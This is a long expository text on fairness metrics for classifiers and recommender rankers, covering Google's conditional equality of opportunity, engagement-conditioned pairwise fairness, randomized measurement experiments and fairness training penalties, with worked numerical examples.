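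A small p-value is evidence that a gap exists but does not measure its size. Ritov and colleagues estimated that, at the insurer Garrison, white customers paid on average $1.54 less than their risk predicted and minority customers $1.65 more. This estimate assumes that Garrison insured the same number of cars in every zip code, which the researchers call unrealistic. The risk measure is also rough, because it covers all drivers in a zip code, not just those who resemble the teacher. If it misses part of the true risk, some of the remaining association could reflect risk.

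### Conditional equality of opportunity at Google

Ritov and colleagues leave open which variable to hold fixed. Some of the Google researchers who proposed the pairwise criterion had to make that choice in an earlier study of a live classifier. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, January 2019) describes a model that predicts whether an example breaks a product policy. The paper does not name the product, but compares the task to removing abusive comments. Google acts against every example whose predicted score exceeds a threshold τ, so a false positive harms a user who did nothing wrong.

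Several human raters score a small sample of examples between 0 and 1, and their average serves as the truth. Call this average r, and the model's prediction of it r̂. An example with r below τ is within the policy. Ordinary equality of opportunity requires the same false positive rate for such examples in both groups. The conditional version requires this at every value a of a chosen variable h:

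P( r̂ ≥ τ | s = 1, r < τ, h = a ) = P( r̂ ≥ τ | s = 0, r < τ, h = a ), for every a

To turn many comparisons into one figure, Beutel and colleagues define a weighted gap:

gap = sum over a of p(a) × [ false positive rate of group 1 at a − false positive rate of group 0 at a ]

The weights p(a) add up to 1. Beutel and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason to deviate. But if one group's examples are concentrated at a few values of h, equal weights may misrepresent what its members experience. In that case, the weights can follow the group's own distribution, so that values common in that group count more.

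The Berkeley figures show how much this decision can matter. The averages below use the six departments' admission rates with four sets of weights:

| Weights for each department | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Share of all applicants | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| Share of women's applications | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Share of men's applications | 44.5% | 51.5% |

Women's advantage ranges from zero to seven percentage points depending on the weights, though the admission rates never change. Equal weights also give department B, where only 25 women applied, as much influence as any other. Under women's own weights, their much better results in department A and slightly worse results in C and E cancel out, so the gap of zero is not conditional parity. The weighted gap in the Google study can hide opposite errors in the same way, so it should be read together with the separate comparisons.

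### Why the raters' average was held fixed

The groups using Google's product differed in how they used it and whom they addressed. A metric that held the type of use fixed would have allowed the classifier to make more mistakes for some uses than for others, as long as the groups fared equally within each use. Beutel and colleagues objected that such a metric would not help a group that preferred an error-prone use.

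They chose the raters' average instead, because they regarded it as a measure of difficulty. If the raters themselves are unsure whether an example breaks the policy, a mistake by the model is understandable. A larger share of the sensitive group's examples were close to the threshold, so a model could make more mistakes on that group even if it treated equally difficult examples the same way.

A calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* illustrates the problem with comparing all negatives together. Half of group A and 30% of group B are truly positive, and a given score corresponds to the same probability of being positive in both groups. With the same cut-off of 0.5 for both, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B because the groups have different distributions of risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the most useful rule with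 equal false positive rates generally needs a different cut-off for each group, so people with the same estimated risk may receive different decisions.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure risk with a prediction from the data. Beutel and colleagues prefer a measure from outside the model, because the model's own scores could contain the errors being examined. But human ratings can also be biased. If raters give harmless examples from one group higher scores, those examples look difficult, and holding the rating fixed makes the model's mistakes on them seem justified. Beutel and colleagues assume the raters are unbiased and say this is hard to check.

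### How much of the gap the ratings explain

Beutel and colleagues report that the original linear model's false positive rate for one sensitive group, Group 1, was 5.3 times its rate for users outside the group. For a second sensitive group, Group 2, the ratio was 2.18. But when they later compare the linear model with its successors, they give the ratios for the two groups as 2.62 and 1.76.

Holding the rating fixed could produce a drop of this size. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of Group 1's clear examples and 20% of its borderline ones, against 1% and 10% for everyone else. If 40% of Group 1's examples are borderline but only 10% of the others, the overall rates are

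Group 1: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

Others: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The overall ratio is 4.8, but with equal weights on clear and borderline examples it is 2.

Conditioning is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the lower figures. The paper's first analysis used examples sampled in proportion to how much people used them. According to a footnote, the reported ratios compare average false positive rates, which fits the reweighting described above. The charts group examples by average rating, and Beutel and colleagues say that false positives become more common as the rating rises and that different ratings "partially" explain the gap. However, Google removed the numbers from the vertical axes because the tests were sensitive, and the text refers to the same charts for both sets of ratios. If this explanation is correct, the ratings account for a large part of Group 1's disadvantage,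 but its members still faced wrongful action 2.6 times as often as others.

Beutel and colleagues then tried to reduce the remaining gap. Replacing the linear model with a small neural network lowered the ratio for Group 1 from 2.62 to 1.44. Adversarial training, in which the network learns to hide group membership from a second model that tries to detect it, brought the ratio down to 1.04 but was unstable. The researchers therefore added a simpler penalty to the training objective:

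prediction error + λ × | correlation between r̂ and s |

The researchers computed the correlation only over examples within the policy, which gave a ratio of 1.05 and more stable training. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty does not hold the rating fixed, so it pushes towards ordinary equality of opportunity, although the researchers also wanted to improve the conditional version.

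The results for Group 2 show why a ratio is not enough. The neural network reduced Group 2's ratio from 1.76 to 1.25, but false positives became more common both in the group and among everyone else. A separate penalty for each group later brought the ratio down to 1.11, again without lowering Group 2's false positive rate.

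## Pairwise fairness among items with equal engagement

In the classifier study, Google held fixed a variable that human raters supplied. Raters are less useful for a personalised recommender, because users may disagree about the same video. For rankings, Beutel and colleagues instead hold fixed what each user did after clicking.

### The overall definition

A ranker satisfies engagement-conditioned pairwise fairness if

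P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 0, z(j) = e ) = P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 1, z(j) = e ), for every engagement level e

Here j is the clicked item and k is an unclicked candidate for the same query. The formula adds the condition z(j) = e to click-only pairwise fairness, so that it compares only clicked items with the same engagement. Suppose the videos from group 0 that users click and watch for ten minutes rank above unclicked candidates 85% of the time. Videos from group 1 that users click and watch for ten minutes must then also rank above unclicked candidates 85% of the time. The rate can be different for videos that users leave after ten seconds, such as 40%, but it must still be the same for both groups.

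The items with equal engagement are clicked items from the two groups, which usually come from different users and queries. They are not the two items in a pair, because the unclicked item never has any engagement.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, suppose the valued items have high engagement and the clickbait has low engagement. The ranker that treated similar items alike now passes. The one that lifted B's clickbait fails at the low engagement level, and the one that placed B's good items too low fails at both levels.

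### Observed engagement, not predicted engagement

The variable z records what the user actually did. The ranker's prediction, ẑ, enters the definition only through the score g. In their survey, Verma and colleagues instead describe the condition as applying to candidates with the same "predicted engagement score", which would be a much weaker test.

Suppose the ranker underestimates engagement with group B's videos, predicting two minutes of watching for videos that users watch for ten. It then ranks these videos too low. If engineers hold observed engagement fixed, they compare these videos with group A videos that users also watch for ten minutes. The group A videos rank higher, so the comparison reveals the disparity. If engineers hold predicted engagement fixed, they compare the same group B videos with group A videos that were also predicted to get two minutes. Those rank low as well,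 so the ranker passes the test even though its faulty predictions caused a disparity.

Engagement is observed only for the clicked item, so nobody knows how long the user would have watched the other one. Testing whether the ranker predicts engagement accurately for a pair would require the true engagement of both items. Beutel and colleagues give this missing observation as their reason for conditioning on engagement.

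### Comparisons within and between groups

A single accuracy figure for each group does not show which items the ranker wrongly placed on top. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with six candidates, three from group A and three from group B. In one case the user clicks A1, and in another the user clicks B1:

| Clicked item | Ranking, from the top | Accuracy against own group | Accuracy against other group | Overall accuracy |
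|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | 0/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| B1 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | 2/2 | 0/3 | 2/5 |

The clicked item is in fourth place both times, so the overall accuracy is the same. But when the user clicks B1, every item from group A ranks above every item from group B, including the one the user wanted. Beutel and colleagues consider this the worse error, because the ranker places one group higher regardless of the user's interests.

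They therefore add two narrower definitions. **Intra-group pairwise fairness** uses only pairs whose items come from the same group:

P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = s(k) = 0, z(j) = e ) = P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = s(k) = 1, z(j) = e ), for every e

**Inter-group pairwise fairness** uses only pairs whose items come from different groups:

P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 0, s(k) = 1, z(j) = e ) = P( g(j) > g(k) | y(j) = 1, y(k) = 0, s(j) = 1, s(k) = 0, z(j) = e ), for every e

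The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains the intra-group version with a search engine for job candidates. The engine should rank the better qualified of two older candidates first as often as it does for two younger candidates. Under the inter-group version, the engine should order an older and a younger candidate correctly as often when the older one is better qualified as when the younger one is.

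At each engagement level, a group's overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two narrower accuracies:

overall accuracy = (share of intra-group pairs × intra-group accuracy) + (share of inter-group pairs × inter-group accuracy)

This gives 2/5 × 0 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5 for the click on A1 and 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 0 = 2/5 for the click on B1.

The shares depend on how many candidates each group has, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose a ranker has an intra-group accuracy of 0.80 and an inter-group accuracy of 0.60 for both groups, so that it satisfies both narrower definitions. If group 0 supplies 90% of the unclicked candidates, the overall accuracies are

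Group 0: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78

Group 1: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.62

The ranker fails the overall definition by 16 percentage points only because most of the small group's comparisons are against the other group. The six-item example shows the reverse, with equal overall accuracy but very unequal parts. Engineers who care about all three properties therefore have to check each one separately.

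Designers may have reasons to care more about one kind of pairwise fairness than another. Narasimhan and colleagues report that human ratings are sometimes less consistent for pairs from different groups. People who rate sports videos or cooking shows tend to know their subject, but few are good at judging a sports video against a cooking show. In such cases, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest requiring equal accuracy only within groups. A music service might aim to rank jazz tracks among themselves as accurately as country tracks, without constraining how it ranks jazz against country. Click data avoids part of this problem because the same user chooses between the two items. However, intra-group fairness alone would allow a ranker to put all country music above all jazz.

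Dividing items into more groups or engagement levels also requires more data. K groups give K² kinds of pair at each engagement level, so three groups and four levels would give 36 accuracies to estimate. For such cases, Narasimhan and colleagues offer a looser version that averages each group's accuracy over its pairs with all groups.

### What the criterion does not require

All three definitions require equality between groups, but none requires the ranker to be accurate. A ranker that orders candidates at random has an accuracy of 1/2 for every group, every kind of pair and every engagement level, so it satisfies all three definitions.

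The criterion also does not compare one engagement level with another. A ranker that ignores engagement and sorts by predicted clicks would pass if it placed clicked items correctly 80% of the time for both groups, whether or not users valued the items. It would pass even with 50% accuracy for valued items and 90% for clickbait, as long as both groups had the same figures.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes the purpose of adding engagement as avoiding a metric that simply amplifies click probabilities. The criterion does this only in a limited sense. Engineers no longer have to compensate for a group's larger share of clickbait, but the scoring function g still has to rank clickbait lower. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) illustrate the same separation in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, which Beutel co-wrote, with a book recommender that multiplies the predicted chance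 of a click by the predicted rating. They note that ranking by clicks alone would increase clickbait, while ignoring clicks would fill the list with books that look unappealing.

The criterion can still give engineers a fairness reason to rank clickbait higher. If clickbait from group A has an accuracy of 0.60 and clickbait from group B has 0.50, the ranker fails the criterion at the low engagement level. Engineers can fix this by ranking A's clickbait lower or B's higher. The criterion treats these fixes as equally good, though the first is probably better for users. This choice arises in practice, since Google's ranker placed the studied group's items too low mainly when users engaged little.

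The definition of a correct order also still depends on clicks. In the earlier example, a user clicked a misleading video and passed over a better documentary. If the ranker places the misleading video above the documentary, the pair counts as correct. Conditioning on engagement moves the pair into the low level, but it still counts as correct. If the user clicks both videos, the pair is excluded, because the definition covers only pairs with one clicked and one unclicked item. The criterion therefore never directly compares a valued click with a regretted one.

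Graded labels could solve this. In the general framework of Narasimhan and colleagues, the label y can be a quality rating instead of a click, and the item with the higher rating should rank higher, so the documentary would count as the better item. But this requires a rating for both items, and a recommender usually gets data on only the one the user opened.

### Fair predictions can combine into an unfair ranking

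The definitions apply to the final score, g. This matters because different teams often build the models for clicks and for engagement, and each team might make its own model fair. Wang and colleagues show that this is not enough. In their example, a ranker multiplies two scores, which one can think of as a click score and a rating score:

| Item | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
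| Group A, clicked | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Group A, clicked | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B, clicked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, clicked | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Either group, unclicked | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Either group, unclicked | 3 | 2 | 6 |

When items are ranked by the click score alone, each group's clicked items rank above the other group's unclicked items half of the time. The same is true of the rating score. When items are ranked by the product of the two scores, group A's clicked items never rank above group B's unclicked items, while group B's clicked items still rank above group A's unclicked items half of the time. This happens because the two scores rise together in group B but not in group A, which can also stop conditional parity from carrying over to a combined score. The ranker fails Wang and colleagues' version of the metric, which leaves out engagement. It would also fail the version conditioned on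 engagement if users engaged equally with all four clicked items.

Such cases may be uncommon in practice. Wang and colleagues tested several datasets, including one from a large recommender system in production. They found that making each component fair separately made the final ranking mostly fair, but that fixing only one component was not enough.

### Equal accuracy and equal position

Creators care more about where their items appear than about pairs. Beutel and colleagues connect the two with a formula for an item's position in a list of n candidates:

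position of j = n − number of candidates that rank below j

If j is the only item that the user clicks, the number below it is n − 1 times its pairwise accuracy, so

position of j = n − (n − 1) × accuracy of j

For example, an accuracy of 0.7 in a list of 101 candidates corresponds to position 31. Beutel and colleagues use this link between accuracy and position to prove that if a ranker satisfies the overall definition, clicked items with the same engagement have the same expected position in both groups.

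The proof multiplies accuracy by the length of the list and assumes that equal accuracies give equal results. This is true if all lists have the same length, a condition that Beutel and colleagues do not state. Without it, the theorem can fail. Suppose that each group gets half of its clicks in lists of 11 candidates and half in lists of 101, all at one engagement level:

| | 11 candidates | 101 candidates | Average |
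|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Group B, accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Group A, position | 3 | 41 | 22 |
| Group B, position | 5 | 21 | 13 |

Both groups have an average accuracy of 0.7, so the ranker passes the pairwise test, but group A's clicked items are on average nine places lower than the other group's. This is because group A's accuracy is low in the long lists, where the same drop in accuracy moves an item down ten times as many places as in the short lists.

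These averages give each click the same weight, which suits a measurement that draws one random pair per query, as Google's did. Counting every possible pair once would give the long lists ten times the weight. The accuracies would then be 0.62 for group A and 0.78 for group B, and the ranker would fail the fairness test. With this count, equal accuracy guarantees equal average position if the two groups' clicks come from lists of the same average length. The problem does not arise when a service always passes the same number of candidates to its ranker.

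Even a correct theorem about average position is of little use for judging how many people see an item, because users mostly look at the top of a list. Suppose that, in lists of 101 candidates, group A has one clicked item at the top and another at position 41, while group B has two at position 21. Both groups have an average position of 21 and an average accuracy of 0.8. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) includes in its comparison a common weighting that counts the first two positions as 1 and every later position p as 1 / log₂ p. With this weighting, group A's items get an average exposure of 0.59 and group B's get 0.23. Raj and Ekstrand point out that pairwise metrics, unlike most of the others they examine, cannot give more weight to high positions.

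### When each group has different users

Holding engagement fixed leaves other differences between the groups' clicks in place, including who the users are. Suppose a ranker knows frequent users better than casual ones, and slightly favours group B with both. At one engagement level, its accuracy for frequent users is 0.80 for group A and 0.85 for group B, and for casual users it is 0.50 and 0.55. Three quarters of group A's clicks come from frequent users, but only a quarter of group B's do. The overall accuracies are

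Group A: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.725

Group B: 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.625

Group B appears to have a ten-percentage-point disadvantage, even though the ranker treats its items better for every user type. This is Simpson's paradox again, with user types in place of Berkeley's departments.

Prost, Packer and colleagues, including Beutel, show in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) that this can happen in a real system. They class the 2019 criterion as a metric that pools all users, unlike metrics that compare groups for each user separately. They measure exposure instead of pairwise accuracy, and prove that a pooled gap between groups has two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the gaps for individual users, with the most weight on users who have many relevant items from both groups. The second depends on which users each group's items are relevant to. A group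 loses exposure if its items mostly suit users for whom the ranker performs badly, or users who like so many items that each must compete with many others for exposure.

Prost and colleagues tested a working recommender by having it boost randomly chosen items to high positions. They kept the items that users clicked and were satisfied with, then checked where the ranker had originally placed them. Overall, one group's items had less exposure than the other's. When the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same mix of user characteristics, that group had more exposure. They did not publish the size of either gap. The reversal shows that a test limited to items that satisfied their users can still get the direction of the exposure gap wrong for individual users.

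The reweighting gives only an estimate of the gap for individual users, because a service seldom records one user's reactions to several items. In 160 simulations where the true gap was known, the pooled gap differed from it by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate by 0.9.

Prost and colleagues leave the choice between the two kinds of metric to the people who run each service. The pooled figure still describes a real disadvantage, because a group's creators lose viewers if a recommender serves their audience badly, even if no single list is unfair to those creators. But the remedy would be to improve the ranker for those users rather than to raise the group's items in every list.

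### What misordered pairs mean for creators

None of this explains why a misordered pair should count as an injustice. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, object that researchers have never clearly stated the moral reasoning behind pairwise metrics. Beutel and colleagues say they draw on the intuition of Hardt and colleagues, whose criterion concerns decisions such as loans. Being wrongly refused a loan is an obvious harm, but it is less clear what a creator loses when one item ranks below one other item far down a list.

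Fabris and colleagues propose an answer, which is that pairwise metrics measure how dissatisfied producers would be with a ranking. A producer finds their own item in the list, looks at the items above it, and resents each one that is less relevant. For group A's complaints about group B, this gives

dissatisfaction = (1 / C) × sum over i in A and k in B of d(i, k)

where d(i, k) is 1 if item i is more relevant than item k but ranks below it, and 0 otherwise. The constant C scales the total according to the number of pairs.

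Read this way, the formula has two weaknesses. It gives a complaint the same weight whether the less relevant item is in first place or hundredth, though producers would surely mind more if it were first. Fabris and colleagues therefore multiply each complaint by the chance that a user looks at the position of the item that ranks too high. The formula also ignores ties, so a ranker can always put group A's item first when two items are equally relevant, without penalty. For these cases, they add a partial complaint with a weight between 0 and 1.

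Ties are especially common with clicks, since all the unclicked candidates count as equal. Suppose a ranker always puts the clicked item first, then the rest of group A, and then the rest of group B. It has 100% accuracy for both groups at every engagement level and satisfies all three of Beutel and colleagues' definitions. Yet it puts group B's items at the bottom of every list unless the user clicks them.

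The argument from dissatisfaction suits a marketplace, where sellers can search for their own products and see which ones appear above them. It is weaker for a personalised recommender, because creators cannot normally see the lists that other people get. Equality of opportunity seems a more natural argument there. It holds that items that served users equally well should have an equal chance of a good position, so it needs a measure of how well an item served its user. Engagement is meant to provide that measure, but several later versions of the metric omit it, including those of Narasimhan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Raj and Ekstrand. A service that applies one of these versions with clicks as the label is using the click-only test.

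## Measuring and training for the criterion in a live recommender

The ranking itself influences what users click, which can distort these accuracies if a service computes them from its ordinary records of what users saw and clicked. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) distinguishes three such effects. Users look more often at high positions (position bias), never see some items (item-selection bias), and trust the system enough to think a top item relevant when it is not (trust bias). All three favour whatever the ranker put on top, so if it places one group too low, that placement will tend to look correct in the click records.

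In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) delivered ten million article recommendations to users of a digital library and a reference manager, and shuffled some of the lists at random. They found a strong relationship between an item's rank and whether users clicked it.

### Two random candidates in positions two and three

Beutel and colleagues therefore collect separate data for the fairness test. On a small percentage of queries, the recommender runs an experiment:

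1. It draws two items at random from the candidates that retrieval returned.
2. It shows them in positions two and three, in random order.
3. If the user clicks one of the two, it records the query, the pair, the clicked item and the engagement that follows.

The researchers then divide the engagement, z, into levels and check which item of each pair has the higher ranking score. Suppose that in 500 pairs, users clicked an item from group 1 and engaged little with it. If the ranker scores the clicked item higher in 300 of those pairs, its accuracy for that group and level is 0.60. This calculation needs only the scores, so engineers can test a new model on the same pairs without showing its rankings to anyone.

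The method resembles an older one for search engines, described in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006). Radlinski and Joachims randomly swapped neighbouring results, so that each was equally likely to appear above the other. They tried this for about three months on a search engine for some 350,000 academic articles and recorded 48,976 clicks. They had no human relevance ratings, so they checked the method by sometimes moving the fiftieth result into the top eight, assuming it was usually less relevant. The Google experiment draws from the whole candidate set, so it also compares items that the ranker would place far apart.

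### What randomization removes and what remains

Random order gives both items the same chance of the better position, so over many pairs neither group benefits from position. Some users will still click the item in position two merely because it comes before the other. This noise pulls every accuracy towards 1/2. If one click in ten is of this kind, true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60 are measured as 0.77 and 0.59. If the noise affects both groups equally, it shrinks the measured gap, here from 20 percentage points to 18, but does not reverse it.

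Random order does not correct for clicks that an item attracts because it looks different from the rest of the list. *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023) found that users are more likely to click such outliers and the items next to them. Two random candidates may well look out of place beside the items the ranker selected. If this happens more often to one group's items, they will get extra clicks that have little to do with interest. The ranker's scores do not account for these clicks, so the group's measured accuracy falls and its items appear under-ranked.

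Drawing the pair at random gives every candidate a chance to appear, but the experiment doesn't cover items that retrieval left out. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) proposes a way to avoid candidate sets that are "irrecoverably unfair". The service chooses candidates separately for each group and adds more until even a cautious estimate of the number of relevant items reaches a target. When predictions about a group are poor, the candidate list gets longer and ranking gets slower.

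Retrieval can also reintroduce the clickbait problem. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers often tune this stage for a single outcome, such as clicks. Clickbait can then displace better items before the candidates reach a ranker that accounts for engagement.

Nor can randomization reveal how the user would have engaged with the unclicked item.

### How many clicks the comparison needs

Only a small fraction of the experimental queries lead to a click on either item. A service also has reason to keep the experiment small, because each pair takes two prominent positions away from items the ranker scored higher. Dividing the few clicks into engagement levels makes each comparison less precise.

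If a group has n clicks and an accuracy of p, the standard error of its measured accuracy, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For the gap between two groups with the same p and n, it is √2 times as large. With an accuracy of 0.7, this gives:

| Clicks per group in the comparison | Standard error of the gap | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all clicks together) | 0.020 | ± 0.04 |
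| 250 (each of four equal levels) | 0.041 | ± 0.08 |
| 50 (a rare level) | 0.092 | ± 0.18 |

A true gap of five percentage points would usually be detectable when all the clicks are pooled, but not at a single level. Each group would need 4,000 clicks, four times as many, to bring the standard error back to 0.02 at every level. Testing four levels also makes a false alarm more likely. Even if the ranker is perfectly fair, there is a 19% probability that at least one level shows a gap outside its 95% margin.

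Averaging the gaps over four equally sized levels brings the standard error back to 0.02, so conditioning loses no precision for the average alone. A simple average is less precise when the levels differ in size. If each group's 1,000 clicks split into 700, 200, 50 and 50, the standard error of the simple average is 0.035, because the two rare levels get as much weight as the common ones.

The gap is even harder to measure for small groups. If a group makes up 0.2% of the candidates for every query, about 4,000 of a million random pairs would contain one of its items and only four would contain two. The real number of pairs with two is probably higher, because candidates for the same query tend to be alike. Collecting more clicks on other groups' items hardly helps, because with 1,000 clicks on the small group's items, the standard error of the gap cannot fall below 0.014 overall, or 0.029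 at each of four equal levels.

### The training penalty

The experiment also supplies data for improving the ranker. Beutel and colleagues adapt the correlation penalty from the earlier classifier study, which discouraged predictions from varying with group membership. For a ranker, the penalty has to concern pairs:

training objective = sum of prediction errors + | correlation between A and B |

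A = [ g(j) − g(k) ] × [ y(j) − y(k) ]

B = [ s(j) − s(k) ] × [ y(j) − y(k) ]

Here j and k are the two items of an experimental pair, in either order. Training looks for the model that makes the whole objective as small as possible. The parts work as follows:

- The **prediction errors** measure how far the predicted click and engagement were from what users did, over the ordinary training data. They keep the ranker accurate.
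- **y(j) − y(k)** is 1 if the user clicked j and −1 if the user clicked k. It makes both formulas subtract the unclicked item from the clicked one, whichever comes first.
- **A** is therefore the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score. It is positive when the ranker orders the pair correctly.
- **B** is 1 if the user clicked an item from group 1 and passed over one from group 0, and −1 in the opposite case. If both items come from the same group, B is 0.
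- The **absolute correlation** is large when the ranker separates clicked from unclicked items better for one group than for the other. Taking the absolute value penalises an advantage for either group.

In an example with four pairs of items from different groups, A is −0.1 and 0.1 when users click group 1's items, and 0.3 and 0.5 when they click group 0's. The correlation between A and the clicked item's group is −0.89, so the penalty is 0.89. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by raising the first two values of A by 0.4 or by lowering the other two by 0.4. Lowering them would make the ranker less accurate for group 0 without helping group 1's items in these pairs. Since the penalty is zero either way, only the prediction errors make training favor the first solution.

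The penalty uses score differences, which change smoothly, because accuracy is awkward to train on. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and most of them don't change the order of a pair, so accuracy doesn't show which adjustments help.

B is 0 for every same-group pair, so the formula cannot detect whether the ranker orders items better within one group than within the other. Beutel and colleagues write that restricting the data to pairs from different groups serves "intra-group" fairness, but they appear to mean "inter-group", which is what they trained for.

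To hold engagement fixed during training, engineers can sort the pairs by engagement level and compute the penalty separately at each level. Otherwise, opposite errors at low and high engagement may cancel. The separate correlations are noisier because each uses fewer pairs, so training penalizes the model for differences that do not exist. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction with 100 pairs, and about 0.2 with 25.

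The penalty has an advantage for services that know the group of only a few items, as Google did. It needs group labels for the experimental pairs during training, but the finished ranker does not use them. Methods that rearrange the final list by group would need a label for every item.

### The production study

Beutel and colleagues tested the penalty on a large, unnamed recommender at Google. Its ranker was a neural network that predicted clicks and several kinds of engagement and kept learning from new data. They compared one sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the remaining items. They used a random half of the experimental pairs for the penalty and the other half for evaluation. Because the subgroup was small, they rebalanced the training pairs until its items made up about half of the clicked items.

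The test model had the same architecture as the production model, plus the penalty on inter-group pairs. Since a live system changes constantly, the researchers trained a set of test models and reported one they picked at random.

They divided engagement into four levels, averaged each group's accuracy over the levels with equal weight, and reported only a ratio:

advantage of other items = ( average accuracy for other items / average accuracy for subgroup items ) − 1

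| Pairs compared | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-group | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Intra-group | 14.9% | 16.7% |

These figures are relative differences, not percentage points. For example, an advantage of 35.6% would fit accuracies of about 0.81 and 0.60, which are 21 points apart.

The overall advantage before training was smaller than either of the other two. This is possible because nearly all pairs with a clicked non-subgroup item are intra-group, while most pairs with a clicked subgroup item are inter-group. Google withheld the absolute accuracies, but its ratios would fit these:

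- 0.65 when the user prefers one non-subgroup item to another
- 0.81 when the user prefers a non-subgroup item to a subgroup item
- 0.60 when the user prefers a subgroup item to a non-subgroup item

The overall figures are then roughly 0.65 and 0.60, an advantage of 8%, while the inter-group figures are 0.81 and 0.60, an advantage of 35%. A service that measured only the overall figures would have missed most of the gap.

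Over all pairs, the production model ranked subgroup items too low at low engagement and slightly too high at high engagement, but in inter-group pairs it ranked them too low at every level. After training, the gap nearly closed in inter-group pairs and largely closed overall, partly because accuracy fell for the other items. Subgroup items gained exposure, but most live tests showed no change in overall engagement.

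The penalty did not target intra-group accuracy, so it is unsurprising that this did not improve. Beutel and colleagues regard the rise from 14.9% to 16.7% as little change, though they give no margin of error. They attribute the original disadvantage partly to the subgroup's small size, which means its items are often similar and hard to tell apart. When they removed pairs of very similar subgroup items, they found no meaningful difference between the groups.

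The study gives good evidence that the penalty can reduce a large inter-group gap in a working recommender, but much less evidence about conditioning on engagement. Beutel and colleagues describe separate penalties for each level of engagement as an option but do not say whether the test model used them. They report neither a comparison between conditioned and click-only training nor a count of clickbait in the resulting lists, so the study does not show whether conditioning reduces clickbait.

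### Later ways to train for pairwise fairness

A penalty of zero does not guarantee equal accuracy. In inter-group pairs, zero correlation means only that the average score difference is the same whichever group's item the user clicked. For example, users might click group 1's items in four pairs, with score differences of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 1.1, and group 0's items in four others, each with a difference of 0.2. Both averages are 0.2, so the penalty is zero, but accuracy is 25% for group 1 and 100% for group 0.

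Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with a penalty that compares the two whole distributions. Its kernel gives two score differences a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart:

penalty = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

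When the distributions match, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. For the eight pairs above, the penalty is about 1.6 with the kernel width that Prost and colleagues used in a smaller experiment.

Both penalties were tested on a large production recommender by measuring the gap at each level of satisfaction after the click and adding up the gaps. The correlation penalty reduced the total by 60%. The kernel penalty reduced what remained by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original gap, with no overall effect on the system's performance. These results suggest that the kernel penalty is the better choice, but they too include no comparison with click-only training.

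Narasimhan and colleagues object that engineers can't choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness with the 2019 ranking objective, which lacks the classifier version's adjustable penalty weight. The ranking objective also handles only two groups. They instead set a limit on the gap, such as 0.02, and look for the most accurate ranker within it. During training, one procedure improves the ranker while another raises the weight on any limit the ranker exceeds, which automatically finds a suitable weight for each group. The same method could set a separate limit for every engagement level, but each limit would need enough clicks to be meaningful.

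A service also has to decide which of its models to train this way. The production recommender that Wang and colleagues tested multiplied a click prediction by two predictions of satisfaction. Its accuracy on inter-group pairs was 0.586 for one group and 0.741 for the other. The gap was 0.102 when they ranked items by the click prediction alone, and 0.178 and 0.108 when they ranked by each satisfaction prediction alone. Predicting satisfaction therefore did not remove the disparity. Adding a kernel penalty to only one model left an overall gap of 0.067 to 0.088, depending on which model, while adding it to all three reduced the gap to 0.013.

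## What the criterion costs in calibration, accuracy and exposure

The training penalty narrows the gap between groups by changing the ranker's scores. The scores may then predict clicks less well, and some items may rank higher than their clicks justify.

### Why calibrated predictions can put one group last

Beutel and colleagues prove that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. They set engagement aside and consider a ranker that sorts items by predicted click probability. Suppose users click 10% of the candidates from group A and 5% of those from group B. A crude model predicts 10% for every item in A and 5% for every item in B. Each prediction matches the group's click rate, so the model is calibrated within each group. But every A item ranks above every B item, so inter-group accuracy is 1 when the clicked item is from A and 0 when it is from B. Items from the same group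 tie, so breaking ties at random gives both groups an intra-group accuracy of 1/2. If half of each group's pairs are inter-group, the overall accuracy is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

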